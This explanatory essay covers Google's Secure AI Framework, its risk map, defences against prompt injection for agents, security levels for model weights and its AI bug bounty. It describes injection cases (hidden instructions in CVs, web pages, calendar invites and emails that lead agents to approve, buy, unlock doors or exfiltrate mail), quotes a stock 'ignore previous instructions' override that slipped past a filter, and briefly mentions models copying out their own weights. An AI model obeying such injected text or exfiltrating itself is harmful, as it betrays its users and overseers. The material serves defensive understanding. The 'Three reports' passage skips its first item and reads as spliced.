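# Google's Secure AI Framework and Google's approach to AI security

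## The 2023 framework and Google's case for extending existing security

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a set of guidelines for protecting AI systems against attack. Google published it on 8 June 2023, when companies were hurrying to build language models into their products. It is voluntary and open to any organisation that builds or uses AI. In the launch post, Google named four risks that SAIF should reduce: theft of the model, poisoning of its training data, prompt injection, and extraction of confidential information from the training data. Google wanted AI to be secure by default, meaning protections are on unless someone turns them off.

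Training turns a large body of data into model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. An attacker who reaches the data before training can poison it, which means altering it to change how the model behaves. Models can also memorise parts of their training data, and a persistent user may then extract private details such as a name or an account number. Once a language model is in use, an attacker can try prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user writes the prompt, hoping to get content that the developer has told the model to refuse.

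Google deliberately based its response on familiar security practices. A security control is any measure that lowers a security risk, such as access limits, encryption, logging or code review, and most large organisations have hundreds of them. Phil Venables, then chief information security officer of Google Cloud, said in Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023) that such basics can manage many of the risks of AI, and that mature organisations already follow many of the practices in SAIF. Techzine's *Google’s Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* likewise described much of the framework as familiar from conventional software development.

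### The six elements, applied to a chatbot

An implementation guide, Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, lays out four steps. A retailer that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their orders, for example, would first define what problem the bot solves, what data it needs, and who will talk to it. A model that takes input from the public needs different protection from one that trades stocks internally, and a company that buys a ready-made model has different concerns from one that trains its own. If the retailer buys a model, it can focus less on the training platform and more on what customers type and what the bot can look up.

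The second step is to assemble a team. Google lists nine groups that should be on it, including security, legal, privacy, data science and the owners of the business case. The third step is a primer on how AI models work, so that the lawyer and the auditor can judge the risks. The retailer turns to SAIF's six elements only after these steps. Google describes the elements as levers rather than a sequence.

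*Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem* is the broadest element and the closest to ordinary practice. The retailer checks which of its existing controls cover the chatbot, including access rules on the order database, encryption, and reviews of the code around the model. The list of things to protect now also includes model files, training data, and a record of where that data came from. Google also suggested adapting defences against SQL injection, an old attack on databases, to prompt injection. It advised retraining existing security staff, since they can learn AI faster than an AI specialist can learn the company.

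Under *Extend detection and response*, the retailer's security team keeps watching its logs and maintaining its incident plan, but also monitors the bot's inputs and outputs. The plan now needs to cover cases where the bot writes something hateful or gives away private data, which are incidents even if nobody has broken into a server.

*Automate defences* extends long-standing security automation by using AI models for some of the work. In the guide's malware analysis example, a model explains malicious code, and the analyst then has it draft a detection rule. People still make the important decisions, such as what counts as a threat, because the model can be wrong. Google has since taken automation much further with Big Sleep and CodeMender. In July 2026 it added a model that helps defenders find, validate and patch software vulnerabilities, according to Popa and Flynn's *Introducing Gemini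 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026).

*Harmonise platform-level controls* contains little that is new. If the retailer's marketing department buys a second chatbot, both bots should use the same access system and filters. *Adapt controls* starts with an established practice, the red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses), but the fixes are less familiar. When a red team gets the bot to reveal another customer's address, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Google recommends using the finding to improve the defences and the training data, and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected examples.

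The last element, *Contextualise AI system risks in surrounding business processes*, is ordinary risk assessment with an inventory of models added. The retailer works out which duties fall on it and which fall on the model's supplier. It also spends more on protection where a mistake could hurt someone, so a model that helps decide on loans gets more than one that writes advertisements.

The retailer can use two kinds of protection at several of these points. A deterministic control is a fixed rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, with the same result every time. For example, the bot's database account can read only the logged-in customer's orders. A reasoning-based defence relies on a model's judgement. For instance, a second model can inspect each message for signs of an attack. If the bot could also issue refunds, it would be an AI agent, a system that uses software tools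 to pursue a goal set by a user. Google extended SAIF to agents in October 2025, as SAIF 2.0.

### The argument for extension

Google's reasoning, spread over the guide and a companion paper from Google Cloud's security office, comes to roughly this:

1. AI systems consist largely of ordinary software, data, servers and networks, and attackers threaten these in the usual ways.
2. The controls that protect ordinary software, data, servers and networks therefore protect those parts of an AI system too.
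3. Where a control fits badly, an organisation can adapt it. Where none exists, a review will show the gap and the organisation can fill it.
4. Separate frameworks overlap, which adds cost and complexity.

So an organisation should extend the security programme it has, and not build a second one for AI.

The point about cost is plausible, though Google gives no figures for it. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which assumes that a review can find the gaps and a further control can close them. The companion paper, *Securing AI* by Chuvakin, Stone and Popova-Jones, is the better place to test this assumption because it sets out similarities and differences side by side for each area of security it covers.

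They find that AI and conventional systems both face intruders, malware, data theft and attacks through suppliers, and that the same threat modelling methods work for both. The difference is that data programs an AI system, so tampering with the data can be a way of tampering with the software. Altering a customer record in a conventional application changes only that record, but the same change in a training set may alter what the program does.

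AI applications can still have the old security flaws, such as injected input, overflows and careless configuration. But AI systems are less deterministic than conventional software, so the same input may not produce the same output, and passing a test once is weaker evidence that the system will pass it again. Chuvakin and colleagues add that testing should include adversarial inputs, which many application security engineers have never worked with, and that the people who build AI systems may lack security training.

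Data security requires access control, encryption and backups for both AI and conventional systems, but a model may also have memorised some of its training data. If the weights contain a customer's address, encrypting the customer database does not protect that copy, and administrators cannot find it and delete it.

Opacity makes each of these harder to deal with. An engineer who finds a flaw in a conventional program can read the code, change it and run the test again. Engineers mostly can't read a large model's workings in this way, and changing the model and retesting it proves less. Many of the remedies in *Securing AI* therefore work around the model, by filtering and logging what goes in and out, restricting access, and watching the output for signs of compromise. Chuvakin and colleagues say that AI brings security risks that traditional systems do not have. This doesn't undermine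 the advice to start from existing controls, but it makes filling the gaps a much larger job than the word "gaps" suggests.

### Signing models, and what a signature leaves out

Supply chain security is among the best cases for Google's argument, because people have long worried about whether a downloaded file is the one its maker built and what went into it. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024), by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, describes how people who downloaded freely shared AI models in 2023 and early 2024 received programs that could steal data or open a back door into their machines. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a user loads the file, so an attacker doesn't need to change the weights. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, offered developers a way to sign their uploads with cryptographic keys. Few used it, and Chaudhuri and colleagues think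 this is probably because managing the keys is tedious and easy to get wrong.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, removes most of that work. The developer's tool computes a hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a new signing key to that account. The tool signs the hashes with that key and records the signature in a public log. Anyone who later downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check them against the signature. If they match, the files are the ones the account holder signed. The procedure doesn't depend on what the files contain, so it works as well for model weights as for a web browser.

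In April 2025, Google's open-source security team, with Nvidia and the AI security company HiddenLayer, released the first stable library for signing models, as Slashdot's *Open Source Coalition Announces 'Model-Signing' with Sigstore* reported. A trial on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tied each model to its author's identity. According to the Open Source Security Foundation, users could now check whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor's account.

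A signature does not show how the model was made, and Google (2023) granted that it "cannot answer every question" a user may have. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), a specification that Google helped to launch for ordinary software, supplies some of the missing information. Under SLSA, the system that builds a program also writes a provenance record listing the source code, other components and build steps, and signs it so that later tampering can be detected. Chaudhuri and colleagues apply this to AI by treating training as a build, with the training framework, model architecture code and datasets as inputs and the model as the finished package. If someone later discovers a flaw in a training framework, a company with such records can look up which of its models were trained with it.

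AI development differs from traditional software development in how its datasets change. Programmers keep source code in version control, where a colleague can review each change before accepting it. Datasets are cleaned, copied and extended, often without a new version number, and are too large for anyone to review after every change. Engineers can also add data during a training run. In *Same same but also different*, Google's guidance from October 2025, Chuvakin (2025) warned against applying the software risk model to AI unchanged. He left open whether records should identify whole datasets or individual data points.

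Even a perfect provenance record would not show that the data are harmless. If an attacker poisons a web page before the developer collects it, the resulting model's signature will still be valid and the record will correctly list the poisoned dataset. Google (2025) says that signing could prevent most of the ways to compromise a model along the supply chain. That is credible for tampering with a finished file, but with poisoned data the records help mainly after someone has found the poison and needs to know which models to retrain.

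### Guarding the weights

Ordinary security has an easier task in preventing theft of model weights, because weights are files and companies have long experience of protecting files from thieves. Part of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for severe risks from its most capable models, covers how strictly to protect the weights. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September, as Rijo noted in *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). Google DeepMind says it protects weights with SAIF and Google's common security infrastructure. It describes this approach as defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not expose the whole system.

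The security levels follow a five-step scale from RAND, an American research institute. Google DeepMind adopts the goals of each step but not RAND's specific measures. It recommends a security level for each "critical capability level", a threshold beyond which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
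| Help actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the actors who would gain most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States may want the weights, but automated defence could soften the blow, and stricter security would slow innovation |
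| Change beliefs and behaviour on a scale that causes severe harm (exploratory) | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society has other defences |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could move on faster to more powerful models |
| Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities |

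Google DeepMind added level 2+ to the scale. It builds on RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, isolated environments for handling untrusted input, round-the-clock monitoring for intruders and searches of training data for signs of tampering. All but the last would be familiar to a bank's head of security. Level 3 may add measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may add further isolation of the weights and stronger data centres.

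So the controls do carry over, and the table mostly records a judgement about how much security to apply. For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind accepts that states might try to steal the weights but still recommends a level designed for less capable attackers. It can also set aside the recommended levels if it finds the existing protection adequate, for example because it matches what other developers give to similar models. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes level 2+ but criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

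Google DeepMind expects the same measures to guard against a model that copies out its own weights, a kind of theft that a bank does not have to consider. It concedes that RAND did not design the scale for the part of the framework that deals with AI research and misaligned models, but uses the scale there because it knows of nothing more useful.

### SAIF on Google's own cloud

The 2023 framework was technology-agnostic, and customers asked how to put it into practice. In December 2025, *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) gave them an answer. For each SAIF control, it separates "What we do", the protection built into Google's cloud and models, from "What you should consider", the services a customer has to set up. Against poisoned training data, for example, Google filters the data for its own Gemini models, while a customer who trains a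 model can have Google's Dataplex service raise an alert when a dataset's statistics shift unexpectedly. This partly addresses the problem that signatures leave open, but only for poison that disturbs the statistics.

Curry and Chuvakin (2025), who announced the work under the same title, described the task as "adapting proven security principles to a new lifecycle", and the services listed largely fit this description. To control access to models and data, Curry and Beanish recommend identity management, organisation-wide policies, network perimeters, encrypted processing and oversight of Google's own staff. These are all general cloud services that would protect other systems, such as payroll, equally well. The specialised products operate closer to the model. Model Armor, for example, screens prompts for jailbreak attempts and outputs for sensitive data.

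Google also sells nearly everything in the customer's column. This does not make the advice wrong, but a cloud provider benefits when customers believe that securing AI means making fuller use of cloud security. A company that runs its models elsewhere can adopt the control definitions but must find its own products to implement them.

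## What Google adds for AI: the risk map, prompt injection and limits on agents

Prompt injection is the hardest case for Google's argument that organisations can extend their existing security to AI. In 2023 Google treated it as a fairly easy case and wanted organisations to adapt defences against SQL injection, "such as input sanitization and limiting". Sanitising an input means removing or disarming its dangerous parts before a program uses it.

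### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. Suppose the retailer's website has a box for looking up orders by surname. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command like "find the orders where the surname is ...". Instead of a surname, an attacker can type SQL that ends the surname entry and adds a new command. The database receives one string of text and runs all of it, so the attacker may get every order in the shop.

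Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command without using the surname, so it can only treat the attacker's text as a name to search for. This works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the program doesn't have to detect them.

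A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. The developer's instructions, the customer's question and an email that the model has to summarise all arrive as one stretch of text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to treat marked text as information rather than instructions. But the markers are also just text, so they can't guarantee that the model will treat the email that way.

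In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an objection to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as they can prevent SQL injection, because every defence tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not make. Filters for known phrases are especially weak, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

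David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with little authority can trick into using its own greater authority. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but language models are "inherently confusable", so the designer should limit what a model can do after someone has tricked it. He quotes a rule from an online exchange involving the programmer Simon Willison that a model processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do without a language model for that task.

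The objection is right that language models have no counterpart to parameterised queries, the defence that made SQL injection rare. The sanitising and limiting that Google named in 2023 do carry over, but they only make attacks rarer or less damaging.

Google had conceded the technical point seven months earlier in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, where Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) wrote that current models "do not provide rigorous separation between constituent parts of a prompt". Curry and Chuvakin (2026) nevertheless called prompt injection "the new SQL injection" in Google Cloud's *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, though they meant only that attackers find it easy to use. They advised customers to inspect every input with a product such as Google's Model Armor. Such screening can reduce the number of attacks that get through, and David C thinks no product can guarantee more than that.

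### The SAIF risk map

Google explains more fully what AI changes in the SAIF risk map, which divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, the model and the application, and places 15 risks on this diagram. For each risk, the *SAIF Risk Map* marks where it enters the system and where someone could notice it, and a companion list gives the controls. Google assigns each control to the model's creator, to its consumer (the organisation that builds a product with it), or to both. Five of the risks show the range.

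| Risk | What happens | Who can act | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model exfiltration | Someone steals the model | Creator and consumer | Inventory, access control, secure-by-default tools |
| Data poisoning | Someone alters the training data | Creator | The same three, plus integrity checks and cleaning of the data |
| Denial of ML service | Someone floods the model with costly queries | Consumer | Control over who can use the application |
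| Prompt injection | Text in a prompt makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | Creator and consumer | Filtering of inputs and outputs, adversarial training and testing |
| Rogue actions | An agent does something unintended or harmful | Consumer | Agent permissions, user approval, logging, filtering of outputs |

A security team would recognise most of the controls against theft, poisoning and overload, but prompt injection is less easily handled with familiar controls. Google's *Risks* traces it to a "blurry boundary" between instructions and input data, and lists input sanitisation first among the controls, much as Google did in 2023. Google's *SAIF risk map components* makes the limits of this control clearer, describing input handling as "ripe for more research and development".

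Under this division of labour, if the retailer buys its model, it can do little about poisoned training data except choose its supplier carefully. But the retailer is responsible for the controls against rogue actions, even though a flaw in the supplier's model may cause those actions. This is convenient for Google, which sells models, but it also makes sense because only the retailer knows which refunds its agent should be able to issue.

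Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, announced SAIF 2.0 with an extension of the risk map to agents, new protections in Google's own agents, and the donation of the map's data to an industry coalition. Google's *Focus on Agents* traces a request from the application that receives it, through the model that plans the work, to the tools that carry it out and the software that displays the answer. Each stage gives an attacker another opening. For example, an agent with a memory may store an injected instruction and act on it weeks later during an unrelated task. A third party may also describe its tool deceptively so that the agent uses it for something harmful. The extension adds one control, observability, which lets people inspect the agent's actions, tool use and reasoning through its logs.

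### Limiting what an agent can do

Agents also changed how Google talked about existing security. Chuvakin (2025) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* in June that securing agents "demands a new security paradigm" and that traditional approaches were insufficient. In the same article, he also praised tight permissions, writing that security leaders are often surprised how much a "traditional 1980s-style security control" does for a 2020s agent. These statements are compatible because permissions can stop an agent from deleting a database whatever its model has read, but an agent allowed to send email can still send one the user didn't want.

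Chuvakin was introducing the paper by Díaz and colleagues, who focus on two risks. The first is rogue actions, which an agent can take even without an attacker. If a user writes "email Mike about the project update", the agent may email the wrong Mike. The second is sensitive data disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information, often because an injected instruction caused it to fetch the data and pass it on. Both risks grow as the agent gains access to more tools.

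Google's first principle for agents is that every agent needs well-defined human controllers. The agent must be able to tell their instructions apart from other text, and it must ask for their approval before doing anything critical or irreversible. The second principle is that an agent's powers must be limited. This builds on least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires, but the limits also change with the task. For example, an agent should lose the ability to delete files while it is helping with a short story. The third principle is that people must be able to observe what the agent does and, where feasible, how it planned those actions.

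To enforce these principles, Díaz and colleagues combine two layers of defence. The first is a deterministic policy engine that intercepts each action before it takes effect. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500.

Suppose a user sends an agent to buy running shoes, and a web page it visits contains a hidden instruction to buy gift cards for the attacker. If the cards cost $900, the engine blocks the purchase, even if the injected text has completely taken over the model. If they cost $300, the user is asked to approve the gift cards and can say no. If they cost $80, the purchase goes through. Ten $80 purchases would also go through, unless someone has written a rule that makes the engine add them up. The limit that blocks the $900 purchase would also stop the agent from buying a $600 bicycle that the user wanted.

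Díaz and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure. Writing rules for thousands of possible actions is difficult, and a rule may lack the context needed to judge an action correctly. For example, an agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be following a user's request to "summarise this and send it to my boss", or it may be leaking a secret.

The second layer, reasoning-based defences, is meant for cases like the $80 gift card. Developers train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore injected instructions. They can also add smaller guard models to check for signs of an attack, or use a model to predict whether a plan will end badly. These defences can take context into account, but they offer no guarantee, and new attacks may get past them unpredictably.

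Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, likes the policy engine, partly because users who must confirm everything soon click "yes" to everything. But he struggles to see why defences without guarantees are worth adding. They may be worth adding for actions such as the small purchase. An agent is useless unless the rules let it take some actions freely, and for those actions a defence that catches most attacks is better than none. Willison's doubt is more justified for irreversible actions, where Díaz and colleagues agree that reasoning-based defences are inadequate on their own.

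He also objects that the paper asks developers whether their agent can clearly distinguish trusted from untrusted input, which implies that some can. The objection is fair, because the first principle requires a reliable distinction that its authors say current models do not provide. Software outside the model can record which text came from the user, but once that text is combined with other text in a prompt, the model may still follow instructions from the wrong source.

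Willison's third doubt is that if permissions change with the task and an AI model decides what the task requires, an attacker can try to influence that decision too. Google says permissions should adapt to the user's query and "trusted contextual information", which would answer the doubt if software sets the permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. That seems workable for "buy these shoes". For a request like "deal with my inbox", the software must either grant broad permissions or leave the model to work out what the user meant.

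*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a design that addresses prompt injection outside the model. David C counts the paper among the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. Willison explains that CaMeL's data flow analysis can help identify when an action uses data that an attacker may have tainted. An ordinary rule against emailing after reading a document blocks all such emails. With data flow analysis, a rule could let the agent email a summary to an address the user typed but stop it if the address came from the document.

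In *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack found the paper by Díaz and colleagues useful but wanted it to say more clearly who has to do what. Much of the testing it describes seems to be the customer's job, and it mentions Google's own bug bounty without saying that customers might need one too. The risk map now helps by assigning each control to creators or consumers, but it assigns red teaming and other testing to both, so the division of work between them is still vague. Shostack also asked whose wishes an "aligned" agent follows when a travel company uses Gemini to sell someone a ticket. Díaz and colleagues mean the user's intent, but the company may have other interests.

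### The refund agent

In August 2026, Google published a working example of limits outside the model, *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026). The example is a customer service agent that can issue refunds and run code. A customer with a $149 order tells it to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a script that would reveal the server's secrets. Saboo and Dong assume that the model may comply. They call a standing instruction never to refund more than the order total a "soft constraint" that an attacker can get around.

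Three protections surround the model. The agent signs every change to the database with its own cryptographic key, so that an audit can detect later tampering and trace each entry to the agent that made it. Signing would not prevent the fraud by itself, because a deceived agent would put a valid signature on a $10,000 refund. Code runs in a sandbox, an isolated space with no network connection, so a script can't send secrets out over the network. A gateway checks the prompts going into the model and the database commands coming out.

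The gateway's published code illustrates David C's warning about phrase filters. Its list includes "ignore previous instructions", but the sample attack begins "Ignore all previous instructions", and the extra word gets it past the filter. None of the other listed phrases matches either. The refund still fails because a separate rule blocks any update to the orders table that does not contain the figure 149.00. A real shop would need to look up each order's total rather than use a fixed number, but that is routine programming and does not depend on recognising the attack. Saboo and Dong report no success rates, so their example illustrates the design but does not measure how well it works.

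### Testing Gemini's own resistance

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests the model itself. Gemini acts on a user's behalf with tools that can access their data, and some of the material it reads contains malicious instructions. These could lead Gemini to depart from what the user expects and mishandle the data or its permissions. The tests use adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. They are more demanding than a fixed list of attacks, which a model can learn to resist without becoming much safer against a persistent attacker.

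Google trained Gemini 2.5 on prompt injection attacks and says this significantly improved the model's defences. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists five further protections, including classifiers that look for injected instructions, removal of suspicious web addresses and requests for the user's confirmation.

By April 2026, Google was describing defence against indirect prompt injection as permanent work, not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Google collects new attacks from its own testers, public reports and paid outsiders, then generates variations for training and testing. To measure a defence, it simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched off and then on. This is a sensible design because it isolates the effect of each defence.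 Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often, but does not say how many still work. The only figure given is for the growth in synthetic attack data (75%).

Some outside evidence on the newest models comes from PromptArmor, a security company. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, while an attacker tries to steal data or manipulate systems. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark in which any attack on Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. The company has an interest in presenting its test as the hardest, but if the claim is correct, Carbon resists most published attacks and remains vulnerable to some.

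A low attack success rate gives a single user good protection, but it gives less to a company whose agents read millions of messages. If one injected email in a thousand worked, an attacker who got agents to read a million could expect about a thousand successes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accordingly covers safeguards during use, monitoring after launch and measures to control the model's own actions, as well as training.

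## The AI Vulnerability Reward Program: which flaws Google pays for

Some of the attacks that Google tests Gemini against come from outsiders it pays through a bug bounty. In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules on which security flaws qualify, pays researchers who report them privately, and fixes the flaws. Google has run bounties since 2010 under the name Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP). Google (2023) reported paying over $12 million in rewards for 2022.

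On 26 October 2023, Google extended its bug bounty to generative AI, as it had promised in SAIF and again in voluntary commitments at the White House. Richardson and Hansen (2023) wrote in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that outside researchers discover some of the biggest vulnerabilities.

Bug bounties are easy to extend to AI, except that a flaw is harder to define. An ordinary program has a security flaw if it lets someone do what its design forbids. But a language model can produce false, offensive or dangerous output without being attacked, so Google had to decide which failures it would pay for.

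### The scope in 2023

Google sorted AI flaws into five kinds of attack and set conditions for each.

| Attack | Google pays if | Google does not pay if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | An injection the victim cannot see changes their account or assets, or affects a tool whose answers decide something about them | Users get false or forbidden content in their own session |
| Training-data extraction | The recovered text is sensitive and not public | The text is public or harmless |
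| Model manipulation | A backdoor or poisoned training data alters output that then changes a victim's account or data | The output changes neither |
| Adversarial perturbation | An input reliably fools a security control in a way an attacker can exploit | The model's mistake offers no plausible route to harm |
| Model theft | Someone extracts the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | The copy is inexact, or the model is not confidential |

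A backdoor is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. An adversarial perturbation is an input that makes a model give a highly unexpected answer every time. A string of characters that lets a spammer get any message past a filter would qualify for a reward, but a photo that an app mistakes for a toaster would not. Google also paid for attacks that extracted a product's initial instructions, but only if those instructions contained sensitive information.

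The condition for model manipulation appears to exclude some attacks that could seriously harm users. For example, if an attacker poisons the training data so that a chatbot recommends a fraudulent investment firm, users could lose their savings, but the attack appears to be out of scope because the chatbot has changed nothing in their accounts.

For two years, Google handled these reports through its abuse bounty program, which covered harmful uses of legitimate features, such as flooding Google Maps with fake reviews. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent to the feature and needs protections around it. Prompt injection is closer to an abuse risk, since nobody has a complete fix for it. Rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337, depending on how likely the attack was and how much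 harm it could do.

### The separate programme

Google launched the AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP) on 6 October 2025. It covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or other generative AI is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Some flaws in AI products still fall under Google's other bounty programs. In 2025, for example, researchers reported logic errors in Gemini on Android phones that let someone bypass the lock screen, and Google counted these under its Android bounty.

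The new rules set rewards by the type of flaw and the importance of the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the categories and the largest rewards, and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* adds several smaller ones. These amounts are the maximums for Google's flagship products, before any bonus.

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Maximum |
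|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Obtains private information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants convincing fake content on a Google site, where other users see it without a warning | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts complete, confidential model parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Persistently alters the material a victim's AI works from | $5,000 |
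| Access control bypass | Reaches restricted data that is not sensitive | Lower |
| Unauthorised product use | Switches on server features without permission | Lower |
| Denial of service | Persistently stops other people from using an AI service | Lower |

The flagship tier consists of AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace products such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace products, with rewards of up to $15,000 each for rogue actions and exfiltration. A third tier covers most other AI features, with rewards of up to $10,000. Bonuses for the quality and novelty of a report can raise the top reward to $30,000. One panel now judges every report and pays the highest amount that either the abuse rules or the security rules allow.

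These rules appear to have changed little by late 2026. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that year, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, lists much the same categories and the same $20,000 maximum. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo again described the programme as covering security flaws and specific abuse risks.

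### Three reports

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program does not pay researchers for jailbreaks in their own sessions, such as a prompt that gets Gemini to write something it should refuse.

In the second, they hide an instruction in a calendar invitation. When the victim asks Gemini about the day's appointments, the instruction makes Google Home unlock the front door. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google's own examples of rogue actions include an injection that unlocks a door. Researchers had already used a poisoned calendar event to open smart shutters and turn off lights. If Google treats the front-door attack as a flaw in the Gemini app, the report could earn $20,000 before bonuses.

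The third report describes an email with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant summarise the victim's mailbox and send the summary to the attacker. This is sensitive data exfiltration, worth up to $15,000 in Gmail. Google's abuse rules required researchers to target only their own accounts, so a careful researcher would set up two, one for the attacker and one for the victim.

Direct prompt injection, where users type the instructions into their own session, is out of scope. Indirect injection is in scope if it has a security effect, although SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that prompt injections are out of scope. Kotheimer and Di Bartolo name indirect injection as a cause of the rogue actions and exfiltration that the programme covers. A report of a hidden instruction that only made a summary rude would probably earn nothing.

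The bounty program also uses "rogue action" more narrowly than Google's guidance on agents, where the term also covers mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person named Mike. The program pays only for attacks, so a researcher who finds that an agent often makes this mistake would not earn a reward.

### Should jailbreaks earn money?

Google told researchers that a bounty isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", which it says include jailbreaks and alignment problems. It asks people to report these through each product's feedback function, with details of the model and the context. Its safety teams can then diagnose the behaviour and carry out "model-wide safety training", according to a passage quoted in *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

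This makes practical sense because a bounty works best when each report identifies one flaw that the company can fix and then stop paying for. People can reword a jailbreak endlessly, so the panel would have to decide whether each version was a new flaw.

The number of reports is also a problem. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software because automated submissions had increased and most were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had already tightened the rules in March, after receiving AI-generated reports that invented ways to trigger a bug or described real mistakes in code that never runs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The AI programme remained open, but an unrestricted bounty for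 jailbreaks could attract a similar surge, since software can generate and try thousands of them.

The need for model-wide training is a weaker reason to exclude jailbreaks, because it applies equally to indirect prompt injection. Google trains Gemini against injected instructions and still pays for reports of successful attacks. The rules distinguish the two by their effect on a victim. Bounties for ordinary security flaws similarly seldom pay for attacks that people can carry out only on themselves. The distinction makes sense for most jailbreaks, since a user who gets Gemini to produce an insult has harmed nobody else.

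Not paying for jailbreak reports makes less sense when the user could harm other people. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, the potential victims are people who have never used the product. Google DeepMind counts such help among the severe risks in its safety framework. Yet someone who spends weeks finding a reliable jailbreak of this kind gets no money for reporting it through the feedback function, and may prefer to publish it.

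OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for some jailbreaks of this kind. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes OpenAI's general safety bounty as similar to Google's in that it rewards prompt injections that make agents do harm and excludes forbidden content. OpenAI also offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, if it got a model to answer all five of the company's questions on biological risks. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for new jailbreak techniques that drew detailed answers to a set list of harmful biological questions. In earlier rounds it offered $15,000 and then $25,000.

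Both companies restricted who could take part and required a non-disclosure agreement. The bounties' rules address much of the practical difficulty of rewarding jailbreaks. A fixed list of questions makes it easier to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded, requiring a broadly effective technique rules out trivial rewordings, and selecting participants limits the number of reports. The restrictions also limit what the companies can learn. OpenAI's biological bounty covered a single model in one application for about three months, and only people with relevant experience could apply. Google could run a small bounty like this without paying for every jailbreak.

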